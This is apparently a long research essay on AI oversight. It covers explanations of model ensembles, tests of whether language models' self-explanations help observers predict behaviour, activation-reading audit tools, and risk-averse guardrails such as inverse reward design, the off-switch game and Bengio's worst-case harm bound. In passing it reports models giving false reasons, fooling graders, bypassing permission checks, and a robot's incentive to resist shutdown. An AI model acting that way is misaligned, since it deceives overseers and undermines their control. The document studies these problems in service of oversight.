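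### What combining models does to explanations

All of these studies gave people one model to predict. Combining models often improves the predictions but makes them much harder to follow. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives an example from an American survey with 4,000 respondents. A single readable decision tree explained 28% of the variation in household income among people whose data was not used to build it. An ensemble of 500 trees explained 55%. By Slack and colleagues' method of counting, following a path six levels deep would take 20 operations, so working out one prediction from all 500 trees by hand could take about 10,000.

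Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is for a computer to explain such combinations in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. They considered five questions someone might ask about a single decision, which the table puts in terms of the facts in a refund request. "Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that a method that was always fast would also solve problems for which computer scientists widely believe no fast method exists.

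| Question | One tree | Many trees | One linear classifier | Many linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle the answer, whatever the others are? | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| How few facts would have to change to reverse the answer? | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the answer? | Hard | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| With these facts fixed, how often would the answer stay the same? | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |
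| How much did each fact contribute? | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A linear classifier outputs yes if a weighted sum of its inputs is above some threshold. The last question is about Shapley values, which average a fact's effect over all the orders in which the facts could become known. The third question is hard for one tree and harder for many. The two hard entries for a single linear classifier become easy if the weights are small whole numbers, but the entries for many linear classifiers in those rows stay hard.

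Two linear classifiers are enough to make the first two questions hard. For example, suppose a customer can return any selection of several items with whole-dollar prices. One classifier outputs yes if the total is at least $101, the other outputs yes if it is at most $99, and the shop gives a refund if either outputs yes. An overseer can check whether the second classifier would ever output no by adding up all the prices. But both classifiers output no only if the total is exactly $100, so to check whether the shop would ever refuse a refund, the overseer must find out whether some selection of the items costs exactly that much. This is the subset-sum problem, which Bassan and colleagues use in their proof. It is hard when there are many items and the amounts have many digits. The proof uses five classifiers for the question about the smallest set of facts that settles the answer.

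A clerk could still predict what this pair would do with any particular return by adding up the prices. The computationally hard question is about every possible return at once. Computational hardness is therefore a poor guide to how well people would do in a forward-simulation test, but it matters to an overseer who wants a guarantee that the system will never refuse.

Ensembles with few trees are an exception. Each tree sorts every case into one of its leaves, and choosing one leaf from each tree fixes the combined answer. With *k* trees of *m* leaves each, a computer has to check at most $m^k$ combinations. Three trees with ten leaves each have 1,000 combinations, but ten such trees have ten billion. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions are easy in the technical sense, and only the smallest set remains hard. Shrinking the trees without reducing their number doesn't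 help, so Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

Combining several neural networks makes no such difference, because a computer can quickly merge them into one larger network that gives the same answers. This isn't very reassuring for an overseer, since a single network is already hard to explain.

### Averages that stay simple

Bassan and colleagues mostly studied ensembles that give a yes-or-no answer, either by voting or by comparing an averaged score with a threshold. If the output is the average itself, the result can be as simple as its parts. Like the averaged reward in *The Alignment Auditor*, an average of linear regressions stays linear:

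$$\sum_k w_k\Big(b_k + \sum_j \beta_{kj}\,x_j\Big) = \sum_k w_k b_k + \sum_j\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\beta_{kj}\Big)x_j.$$

Here $b_k$ is the constant in model *k* and $\beta_{kj}$ is its coefficient for feature *j*. Suppose one apartment model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and another adds $250,000 and $1,200. With equal weights, the average adds $300,000 and $1,100. A person could follow the averaged model as easily as either original. As with the two models of late refunds, the averaged coefficients might not mean anything by themselves, but people could still use them to predict the averaged model's output.

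The average stays this small only if the models use the same features. If the second model used the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway instead, the average would have four features. An average over many regressions that each leave out different variables may well include every variable, which would make it more like the clear eight-feature model that people simulated worst.

The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after the yes-or-no decision. In the returns example, the two classifiers' scores are the total minus 101 and 99 minus the total, and each outputs yes if its score is at least zero. The two scores average −1 whatever the total is. A shop that averaged the scores first would have a very simple rule, but it would refuse every return, while the original pair refuses only returns of exactly $100.

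### Testing people on an average

There is little evidence about how well people predict from an average. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring forests of decision trees, includes a user study, but the study had only two participants, both experts, and mainly tested whether the tool was usable. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) warns that a single representative tree may oversimplify a forest, and proposes grouping similar trees and building one artificial tree for each group. It evaluates these artificial trees by their performance and complexity, in simulations and on benchmark data.

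None of these studies asked people to predict a system from a posterior average over its possible objectives. The apartment experiments come closest in method, but they kept the predictions the same and varied only the presentation. Averaging over objectives changes the predictions, so a test would have to separate any gain in accuracy from any loss caused by the average being harder to follow.

The shop could test this with three groups of clerks. One group would get only the policy hypothesis, another the three hypotheses with their weights, and the last a table of averaged forecasts for a few typical requests. All three would then predict the assistant's behavior on the same new requests. The clerks should give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, because the policy hypothesis and the average both make a refusal on day 45 more likely than a refund and so would lead to the same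 yes-or-no answer.

The overseer could then calculate two errors for each clerk. One is the distance between the clerk's probability and the one the description implies, which would show how well the clerk followed the description. The other is the squared error between the clerk's probability and what the assistant did, which would show how useful the description was. If clerks given the average followed their description less closely but predicted the assistant better, the average would be worth its difficulty, at least for forecasting.

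The weights change with every out-of-policy request, which complicates the test. If the overseer updates the weights, the test measures only whether the clerks can use them. If the clerks update the weights themselves, the test also measures whether they can apply Bayes' rule, and many people who could use the average would probably fail at that. Running the test both ways would show which step people get wrong.

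## Test a stated explanation on changed inputs

A clerk who finds three weighted hypotheses hard to use might just ask the refund assistant why it paid. Suppose the assistant again says it gave a refund on day 45 because the parcel was late. That answer is a single hypothesis about one decision, and it implies that the assistant should usually refuse if the parcel was on time. The overseer can test this by removing only the delay and submitting the request again.

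### From one edit to a score

Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the overseer should run each version several times. Suppose the assistant pays 27 times out of 30 on the original request and 25 times out of 30 when the parcel arrived on time. When the overseer leaves the parcel late but deletes the customer's remark about a lawyer, it pays only 4 times out of 30. The explanation was wrong, and the overseer has found a better one. (The assistant needn't have lied. Nothing guarantees that a model's account of an answer describes what produced the answer.)

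One failure doesn't show whether the assistant's explanations are useful in general. To measure that, the overseer collects many decisions with their explanations and prepares a changed version of each request. An observer sees the original request, the decision and the changed request, and predicts the new decision. The observer then reads the explanation and predicts again. The overseer runs the changed requests and compares both sets of predictions with the assistant's actual decisions.

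Suppose the observer gets 140 of 200 changed requests right without the explanations. Reading them corrects 26 wrong predictions and spoils 8 right ones, so the new total is 158. Accuracy has risen from 70% to 79%, and the difference of 9 points is the simulatability gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

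$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

Here *A* is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. In the example, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanations made the observer less accurate. A more experienced observer who goes from 180 right to 186 also has a normalized gain of 0.30, although accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points. An overseer deciding whether explanations are worth the reading time needs both the normalized gain and the change in accuracy.

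The observer without the explanation still has the request, the decision and their own common sense, and can weigh every reason for the decision they can think of. The test therefore compares something like an informal average over those reasons with a single stated reason.

### Scores without a baseline

Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024), using yes-or-no questions. They measured precision, which is how often an observer correctly predicts the model's answers on changed inputs where the explanation seems to settle the answer, and generality, which is how varied those inputs are. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues describe a model that says dolphins can swim and explains that all aquatic animals can. An observer would then expect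 it to say that starfish can swim. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the observer about the model, even though the model is right about starfish. An explanation that mentioned only dolphins would avoid this mistake but would apply to hardly any other questions.

Chen and colleagues found that explanations from models such as GPT-4 had low precision, and that the explanations people found plausible were not more precise. But they measured accuracy only with the explanation, so their scores can't show how well an observer would have done without it. Some changed questions were also poor tests because they depended on beliefs the explanation didn't cover. In one of their examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The observer must then predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill,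 but the explanation doesn't include the bill's weight.

Limpijankit and colleagues extended the method to longer texts, using news summaries and medical advice from GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote an output and an explanation, then three related inputs for each explanation. It split the explanation into separate points, and human annotators checked how many of the expected points appeared in the model's new outputs. The table gives results for two types of explanation: step-by-step reasoning and explanations written after the answer.

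| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Step-by-step | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the answer | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Step-by-step | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After the answer | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The medical explanations tied particular advice to particular symptoms, and only about half of that advice reappeared when it should have. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute this to the model's behavior, because precision rose to 1.00 when they gave the model its explanation to follow. But the model split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news, so some of the difference could be measurement error.

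The high scores for news are also hard to interpret. A stated explanation might be that a summary should include the key event, but most readers would expect that of any summary. Without a comparison with an observer who hasn't read the explanation, a precision of 0.89 doesn't show that anyone learned anything from it.

### More confidence than accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included that comparison. Hong and Roth used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and made follow-up questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote a set, and the other four sets came from controlled edits, such as replacing "all" with "some", swapping a key word for a related one, or adding a relevant fact.

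In the human part of the study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on 50 questions. Their accuracy was 0.614 without explanations and 0.634 with them, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. This combination should worry an overseer because people who feel sure of a prediction are less likely to check it.

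The participants' notes suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up, and had trouble when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation didn't mention. Some also abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

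Hong and Roth also tested language models as observers, or "judges". Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.31 and a stronger one's by about 0.15, compared with 0.02 for people. Part of this difference may arise because the judges could apparently decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions was only 0.405, which is worse than guessing, so explanations may have helped partly by making it more willing to answer. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. A large gain for a model judge is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit.

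### The case for self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence that explanations help. They turned entries from seven datasets, including medical records, employee records and moral dilemmas, into short descriptions with a two-way choice, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The changed input was another case from the same dataset, and outside the moral dilemmas it differed from the original in at most two features. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered and explained their answers, and five judges made predictions about 7,000 pairs of cases.

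On average, the explanations from every one of the 18 models helped. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% after normalization. The next table breaks the results down by judge. The normalized gains follow from the accuracies beside them. A false change is a prediction that the model's answer would change when it actually stayed the same. (The last two judges saw a smaller sample.)

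| Judge | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

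The judges that were best without explanations gained the least from them, even after normalization. The weaker judges often assumed that any change to a case would change the answer, and the explanations corrected much of this error. The false changes suggest that the stronger judges gained less partly because they made this error less often.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models, with similar drops for the other families. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. That may be so, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the replacement. Evidently, the judges benefited mostly from a sensible account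 of why anyone would give that answer, which a capable observer can often work out alone.

The averages also hide some bad explanations. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations left all five judges with the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Across all the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalized gain of −30%, so the judges would have predicted better without them.

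### What form the explanation takes

Some explanations come from feature attribution methods, which alter parts of an input and measure which of them affect the model's output most. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares these explanations with ones that models write themselves. It uses 1,204 pairs of questions about short Wikipedia passages and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, had to predict the model's exact answer to the second question in each pair.

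| What the judge read about the first answer | Gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8 to 9 |
| The model's justification, written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | About 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

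The plain template that named a sentence did much better than the polished version, so fluency evidently wasn't what helped. Step-by-step reasoning produced a large gain, but both questions were about the same passage, so reasoning about the first sometimes came close to answering the second. In one case, the model had already written that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question was when that office was founded.

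The researchers tested for this by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* concludes that most of the gain came from information about the task.

### Explaining surprises in real conversations

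The studies so far used questions that researchers chose in advance, but an overseer more often needs to explain unexpected behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds unexpected behavior and tests explanations of it. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.

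CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads them, picks out unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it in a response. An agent then investigates the behavior by testing 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting 30 new responses for each. The researchers collected only 10 when they needed cheaper training data. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

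In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero to one less than its first input, then adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually wrote that it returned 2 to 9. The agent tried these edits, among others.

| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
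|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the inputs "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment on what each input does | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the program | 93% |

The names "max" and "min" apparently caused the model's mistake. The last edit also rules out the surrounding program as the cause. An explanation with this much support is a good committed hypothesis because it predicts which other names will cause mistakes, and anybody can check those predictions.

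To test other methods fairly, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. By this standard, the lawyer edit in the refund example had an effect and the parcel edit didn't. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each came from an edit the investigating agent had thought worth trying.

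### Three tools that gave no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues then tested three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label. A judge read the transcript and a claim, used one tool up to five times, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A second version of the judge had the transcript but no tool.

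The next table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each score is how often the judge ranks a true claim above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

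No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. It also held when the researchers allowed more tool calls, rewrote the prompts or restored the claims that their quality checks had removed.

The tools did affect the judges' answers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, each tool reversed between 8% and 16% of the answers, but the good and bad reversals roughly canceled out. In one bad case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, after copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the judge that saw them concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The judge with only the transcript traced the name to that setting and predicted correctly.

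The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but both were already visible in the transcript. The judge needed the connection between them, which the autoencoder's descriptions made explicit for only three of 479 true claims. Similar tools had helped auditors find planted objectives, perhaps because a planted objective appears in the activations but not in the prompt.

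In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss the tools. The test covers only questions that anyone who can run the model could answer more easily by changing the input and rerunning it, while Anthropic uses the tools mostly where no such check exists. Most of the behaviors tested were simple mistakes or odd choices, and more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly inside the model. Investigators often want to know what a model represented at the time, for example whether it recognized that its code was hiding misbehavior, and detecting that can be valuable even if it doesn't help them predict the effects of edits. Investigators may also rely on unusually specific outputs, which could be more informative than the average output in the test.

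These are good reasons to keep studying the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in the harder cases. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as no more than suggestive evidence. They point out that claims about what a model believed often imply a prediction. For example, if a model bypassed a permission check because it thought the bypass was legitimate, that explanation is reassuring only if the model would have held back without that belief.

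### Explanations from trained models

CHIVE also produced examples of models giving wrong reasons for their own choices. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning it mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the investigating agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

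Karvonen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behavior. Both improved substantially on new cases and ended up about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. The improvement didn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about one of the two, both models predicted that model's behavior equally well.

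They then trained the two Qwen models to write full explanations and tested these on five judges, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before training, the models' explanations did not improve the judges' predictions beyond what the transcript alone allowed. After training, they helped the weakest judges but made the strongest ones worse. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific predictions about edits, and many of these were wrong. Weak judges, which predicted poorly on their own, could still benefit from them on balance, but strong judges often replaced better predictions of their own with these.

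### When the judge bypasses the explanation

Most of these scores depend on model judges, and a judge can sometimes predict correctly without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, studies this using text classifiers, including one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The judge reads about the classifier, then predicts its labels for new texts.

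The researchers balanced the test so that the classifier was right on half of the texts. A judge that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. But on several datasets, judges scored above 0.7 with only a task description and the class names, and no examples or explanations. To score 0.7, a judge must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches every correct answer. The judges were probably solving the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes.

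Explanations then made little difference to the judges' scores. One method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor" and treated them as evidence against the label. But judges scored 0.712 with either method on the set of texts that included dentists. The clearest gains came on a dataset of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the judges found the task harder to do by themselves.

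Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the judge has to learn what they mean, creates a new problem because it rewards explanations for giving away the labels. The researchers tested a useless explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It beat every real method of the same type because the judge could use it to work out which label meant "surgeon", even though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

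An automated score can therefore fail to separate good explanations from bad ones if the judge can already do the task, or make a bad explanation look excellent if it leaks the answer. Subtracting the judge's score without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues do, corrects for what the judge can already do but not for leaks. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including an uninformative explanation that leaks the labels as a control, testing more of the cases where the model errs, and using several judges. Its judges had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.

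### Why the results disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from all 18 of their models helped, while Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from untrained models' explanations. Differences between the tasks probably account for much of this. A patient record has a handful of named features, so an explanation will almost always mention some that matter. A long conversation contains many possible causes, and the real one may be as easy to overlook as the order of a list. Surprising mistakes are also harder to explain than ordinary judgments, because the reasons that would justify the answer aren't what produced it.

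The studies also differ in how accurate the judges were without explanations. The three weakest judges in Mayne and colleagues' study were right 65% to 68% of the time without them, and gained the most from having them. Hong and Roth's weaker judge gained about twice as much as their stronger one, and the trained explanations in the CHIVE study helped only weak judges. The positive and negative results are therefore fairly consistent if explanations mostly supply what a capable observer would have worked out anyway.

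How much an explanation helps also depends on the choice of edits. Mayne and colleagues used naturally occurring cases, many of which left the model's answer unchanged, and their judges improved a lot by learning to expect no change. CHIVE's false claims were all plausible guesses, so a reasonable-sounding explanation helped less in rejecting them. In Hong and Roth's human study, the gain ranged from −0.02 to 0.06 depending only on how the researchers had written the follow-ups. The best form of explanation also varies. Step-by-step reasoning was far better than short justifications on the Wikipedia passages, about as good in Hong and Roth's study, and worse in Mayne and colleagues' comparison for the Qwen models.

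An overseer therefore can't assume that explanations help in general. A committed explanation is worth using only if observers who read it predict better than observers who have only the transcript. The observers should also be as capable as the eventual overseers, since an explanation that helps a novice may mislead an expert. If clerks at the shop will review the refunds, the shop should test the explanations on clerks, because explanations that help a model judge may not help them.

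Often the overseer can skip the observers and run the AI on the edited input. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, less than the $10 human check in the refund example. Explanations are most needed when nobody can rerun the case, perhaps because it depended on a live account that has since changed. The shop can still test the assistant's explanations on similar cases that it can rerun. If clerks do just as well on those cases without the explanations, the shop should leave explanations out of the case file, because they would mainly make the clerks more confident.

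## Make the system stop or ask when hypotheses disagree

A stated explanation gives an overseer one hypothesis to test. The best argument for keeping many is that safety may not require knowing which one is true. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio proposes that an AI track every plausible hypothesis and refuse any action that even one of them predicts will cause major harm. If the true hypothesis is on the list and predicts such harm, the AI won't act. Disagreement about whether an action would cause major harm is therefore a reason for the AI to stop or ask a person.

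### A written reward as evidence

The same idea can apply to a system's own goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well in tests on dirt and grass. Later the robot meets lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it.

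Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that Alice's reward probably produces behavior she would approve of in the environment she had in mind. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the likelihood is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights Alice wrote, *w* is the list she intended, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The vector $\tilde\phi$ records how much of each feature the robot would typically encounter there if it followed the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. There was no lava in training, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and the evidence doesn't change the robot's uncertainty about lava. This kind of ambiguity makes auditing harder, but it is useful here because it shows where the written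 reward can't be trusted.

But the posterior alone won't stop the robot. Suppose crossing the lava saves 2 points of travel time, and lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points. The average for lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward still crosses. As *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out, maximizing expected reward over a posterior is the same as planning with the mean reward, and here the mean is the reward Alice wrote. A robot that plans for the worst case assumes crossing will score −8, so it goes around.

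Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the posterior with risk-averse planning. In a simulated grid of terrain, their robot avoided lava, even in versions where the designer had never built a lava detector. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for some squares, with one indicating grass and the other indicating the target. A robot that took the written reward literally headed for those squares, while the risk-averse robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

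### Mean, worst case and variance

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions several ways to be risk-averse: choosing actions whose reward varies little across the posterior, maximizing the worst-case reward for each state or for a whole path, and comparing each state with a familiar baseline.

Developers of language models face the same choice when they use an ensemble of reward models, which are networks trained to predict which outputs people will prefer. The next table shows invented scores from four such models for three possible replies. The last column is the mean score minus a quarter of the variance.

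| Reply | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus ¼ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 10, 10, 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Second | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 8, 8, 8, 4 | 7 | 4 | 6.25 |

Each rule selects a different reply. The mean selects the first, which one model scores very low. The worst case selects the dull second reply, and the variance penalty selects the third. Both cautious rules have drawbacks. Under the worst-case rule, a single faulty reward model can rule out a good reply, and adding models can lower the minimum but never raise it. The variance penalty also counts against a reply when one model scores it unusually high. A reply with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 14 has the same mean and variance as the first one, although no model scores it below 6.

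None of the rules helps when every model makes the same mistake. If all four give 10 to a flattering but false reply, there is no disagreement to detect. Disagreement is still useful when it appears. *The Alignment Auditor* found that the variance of its inferred rewards exposed altered texts better than the average did.

Small ensembles can also miss unlikely hypotheses. In a comment on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a LessWrong reprint of Bengio's essay, a former member of the research group CHAI recalls that the best ways to estimate uncertainty about harm in 2021 were to ask the most capable model directly or to combine a handful of capable models, often about four. Both seemed to beat more elaborate Bayesian methods. But if each model is like a random draw from the posterior, an ensemble of four has an 81% chance of missing a hypothesis with a weight of 0.05. Proposals from 2025 and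 2026 combine other things, such as sampled explanations or the scores of many small language models.

### When a system has a reason to ask

A system that can ask a person has a reason to wait even if it only maximizes an average. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that could do something worth *U* to a person, but is unsure what *U* is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. A rational person allows the action only if *U* is positive, so compared with the better of the robot's other two options, proposing gains

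$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative. Suppose a refund on day 45 is worth $50 to the shop if the shop wants to keep its customers, and −$50 if it wants the policy applied strictly. If the first reading has a probability of 0.4, paying the refund is worth −$10 on average and refusing is worth nothing. Asking is worth 0.4 × $50 = $20 on average, because the shop will approve the refund only if the first reading is correct.

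The robot needs to treat the person's choice as information about *U*. If it treats being switched off as a chance event, waiting is never better than its best other option.

The main weakness of this argument is that the reason to defer disappears as the system becomes confident. When the less likely reading has a probability of 0.01, asking gains only 50 cents. If asking takes $10 of a clerk's time, it is no longer worthwhile once the assistant is 80% sure of either reading. If the clerk makes the wrong choice one time in twenty, an assistant that is more than 95% sure does better by not asking, even if asking is free.

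Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of a person's preferences has a reason to resist the off switch unless the person is perfectly rational. They accept that deference isn't always desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also note that a robot that knows exactly what people want might still lack a crucial fact that a person knows.

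The dangerous case for an overseer is a system that is confident and wrong. When the shop's assistant paid customers who mentioned a lawyer, the overseer soon gave one false hypothesis hundreds of times more weight than another. A system that learned its goal from an equally incomplete list of hypotheses could stop asking while it was still wrong, so an overseer also needs a check that doesn't depend on the system's own uncertainty.

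### When only an unlikely hypothesis predicts harm

Suppose the assistant proposes to merge duplicate customer accounts, and the overseer wants to avoid permanently losing customers' order histories. The overseer has three hypotheses about how the assistant recognizes duplicates. One is that it matches postal addresses, in which case it will merge the accounts of people who live together.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of harm | Contribution | Share of the average |
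|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches customer numbers | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.00060 | 4% |
| Matches email addresses | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.00035 | 2% |
| Matches postal addresses | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.01500 | 94% |
| Average | | | 0.016 | |

If the overseer allows actions with less than a 5% chance of harm, the merger passes on the average estimate but not on the worst-case one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the difference by imagining a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm is like taking a vote, and fails if the expert who is right is in the minority. The worst case uses the highest estimate, which is at least as high as the right expert's, whoever that is.

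Real hypotheses have unequal weights, so the worst-case rule needs a way to exclude far-fetched ones. The paper's rule ranks hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps. In the table, α = 0.05 keeps all three hypotheses and gives a probability of 0.3. Raising α to 0.1 drops the third and gives 0.001, a sixteenth of the average. A worst-case rule can therefore be less cautious than an average, which never drops a hypothesis entirely.

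The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis never leaves the set, even if the data come from changing conditions. For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.05 and the accepted risk of failure is 1%, α must be below 0.0005. The proof uses the fact that the weight of a true hypothesis has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior. But an overseer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so they have to make α small enough to protect the least likely hypothesis worth worrying about.

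Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions. An unknown list of ten binary digits determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 hypotheses. The agent sought high rewards and learned from those it received, but any reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game.

In 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail based on the average prevented every explosion when its threshold was strict but allowed many when it was loose. With a small α, the worst-case guardrail rejected nearly everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected very little. At values in between, it performed much like the average-based guardrail, though sometimes with less reward and more explosions. I see no clear practical reason in these results to prefer the worst-case guardrail, whose main advantage is its guarantee.

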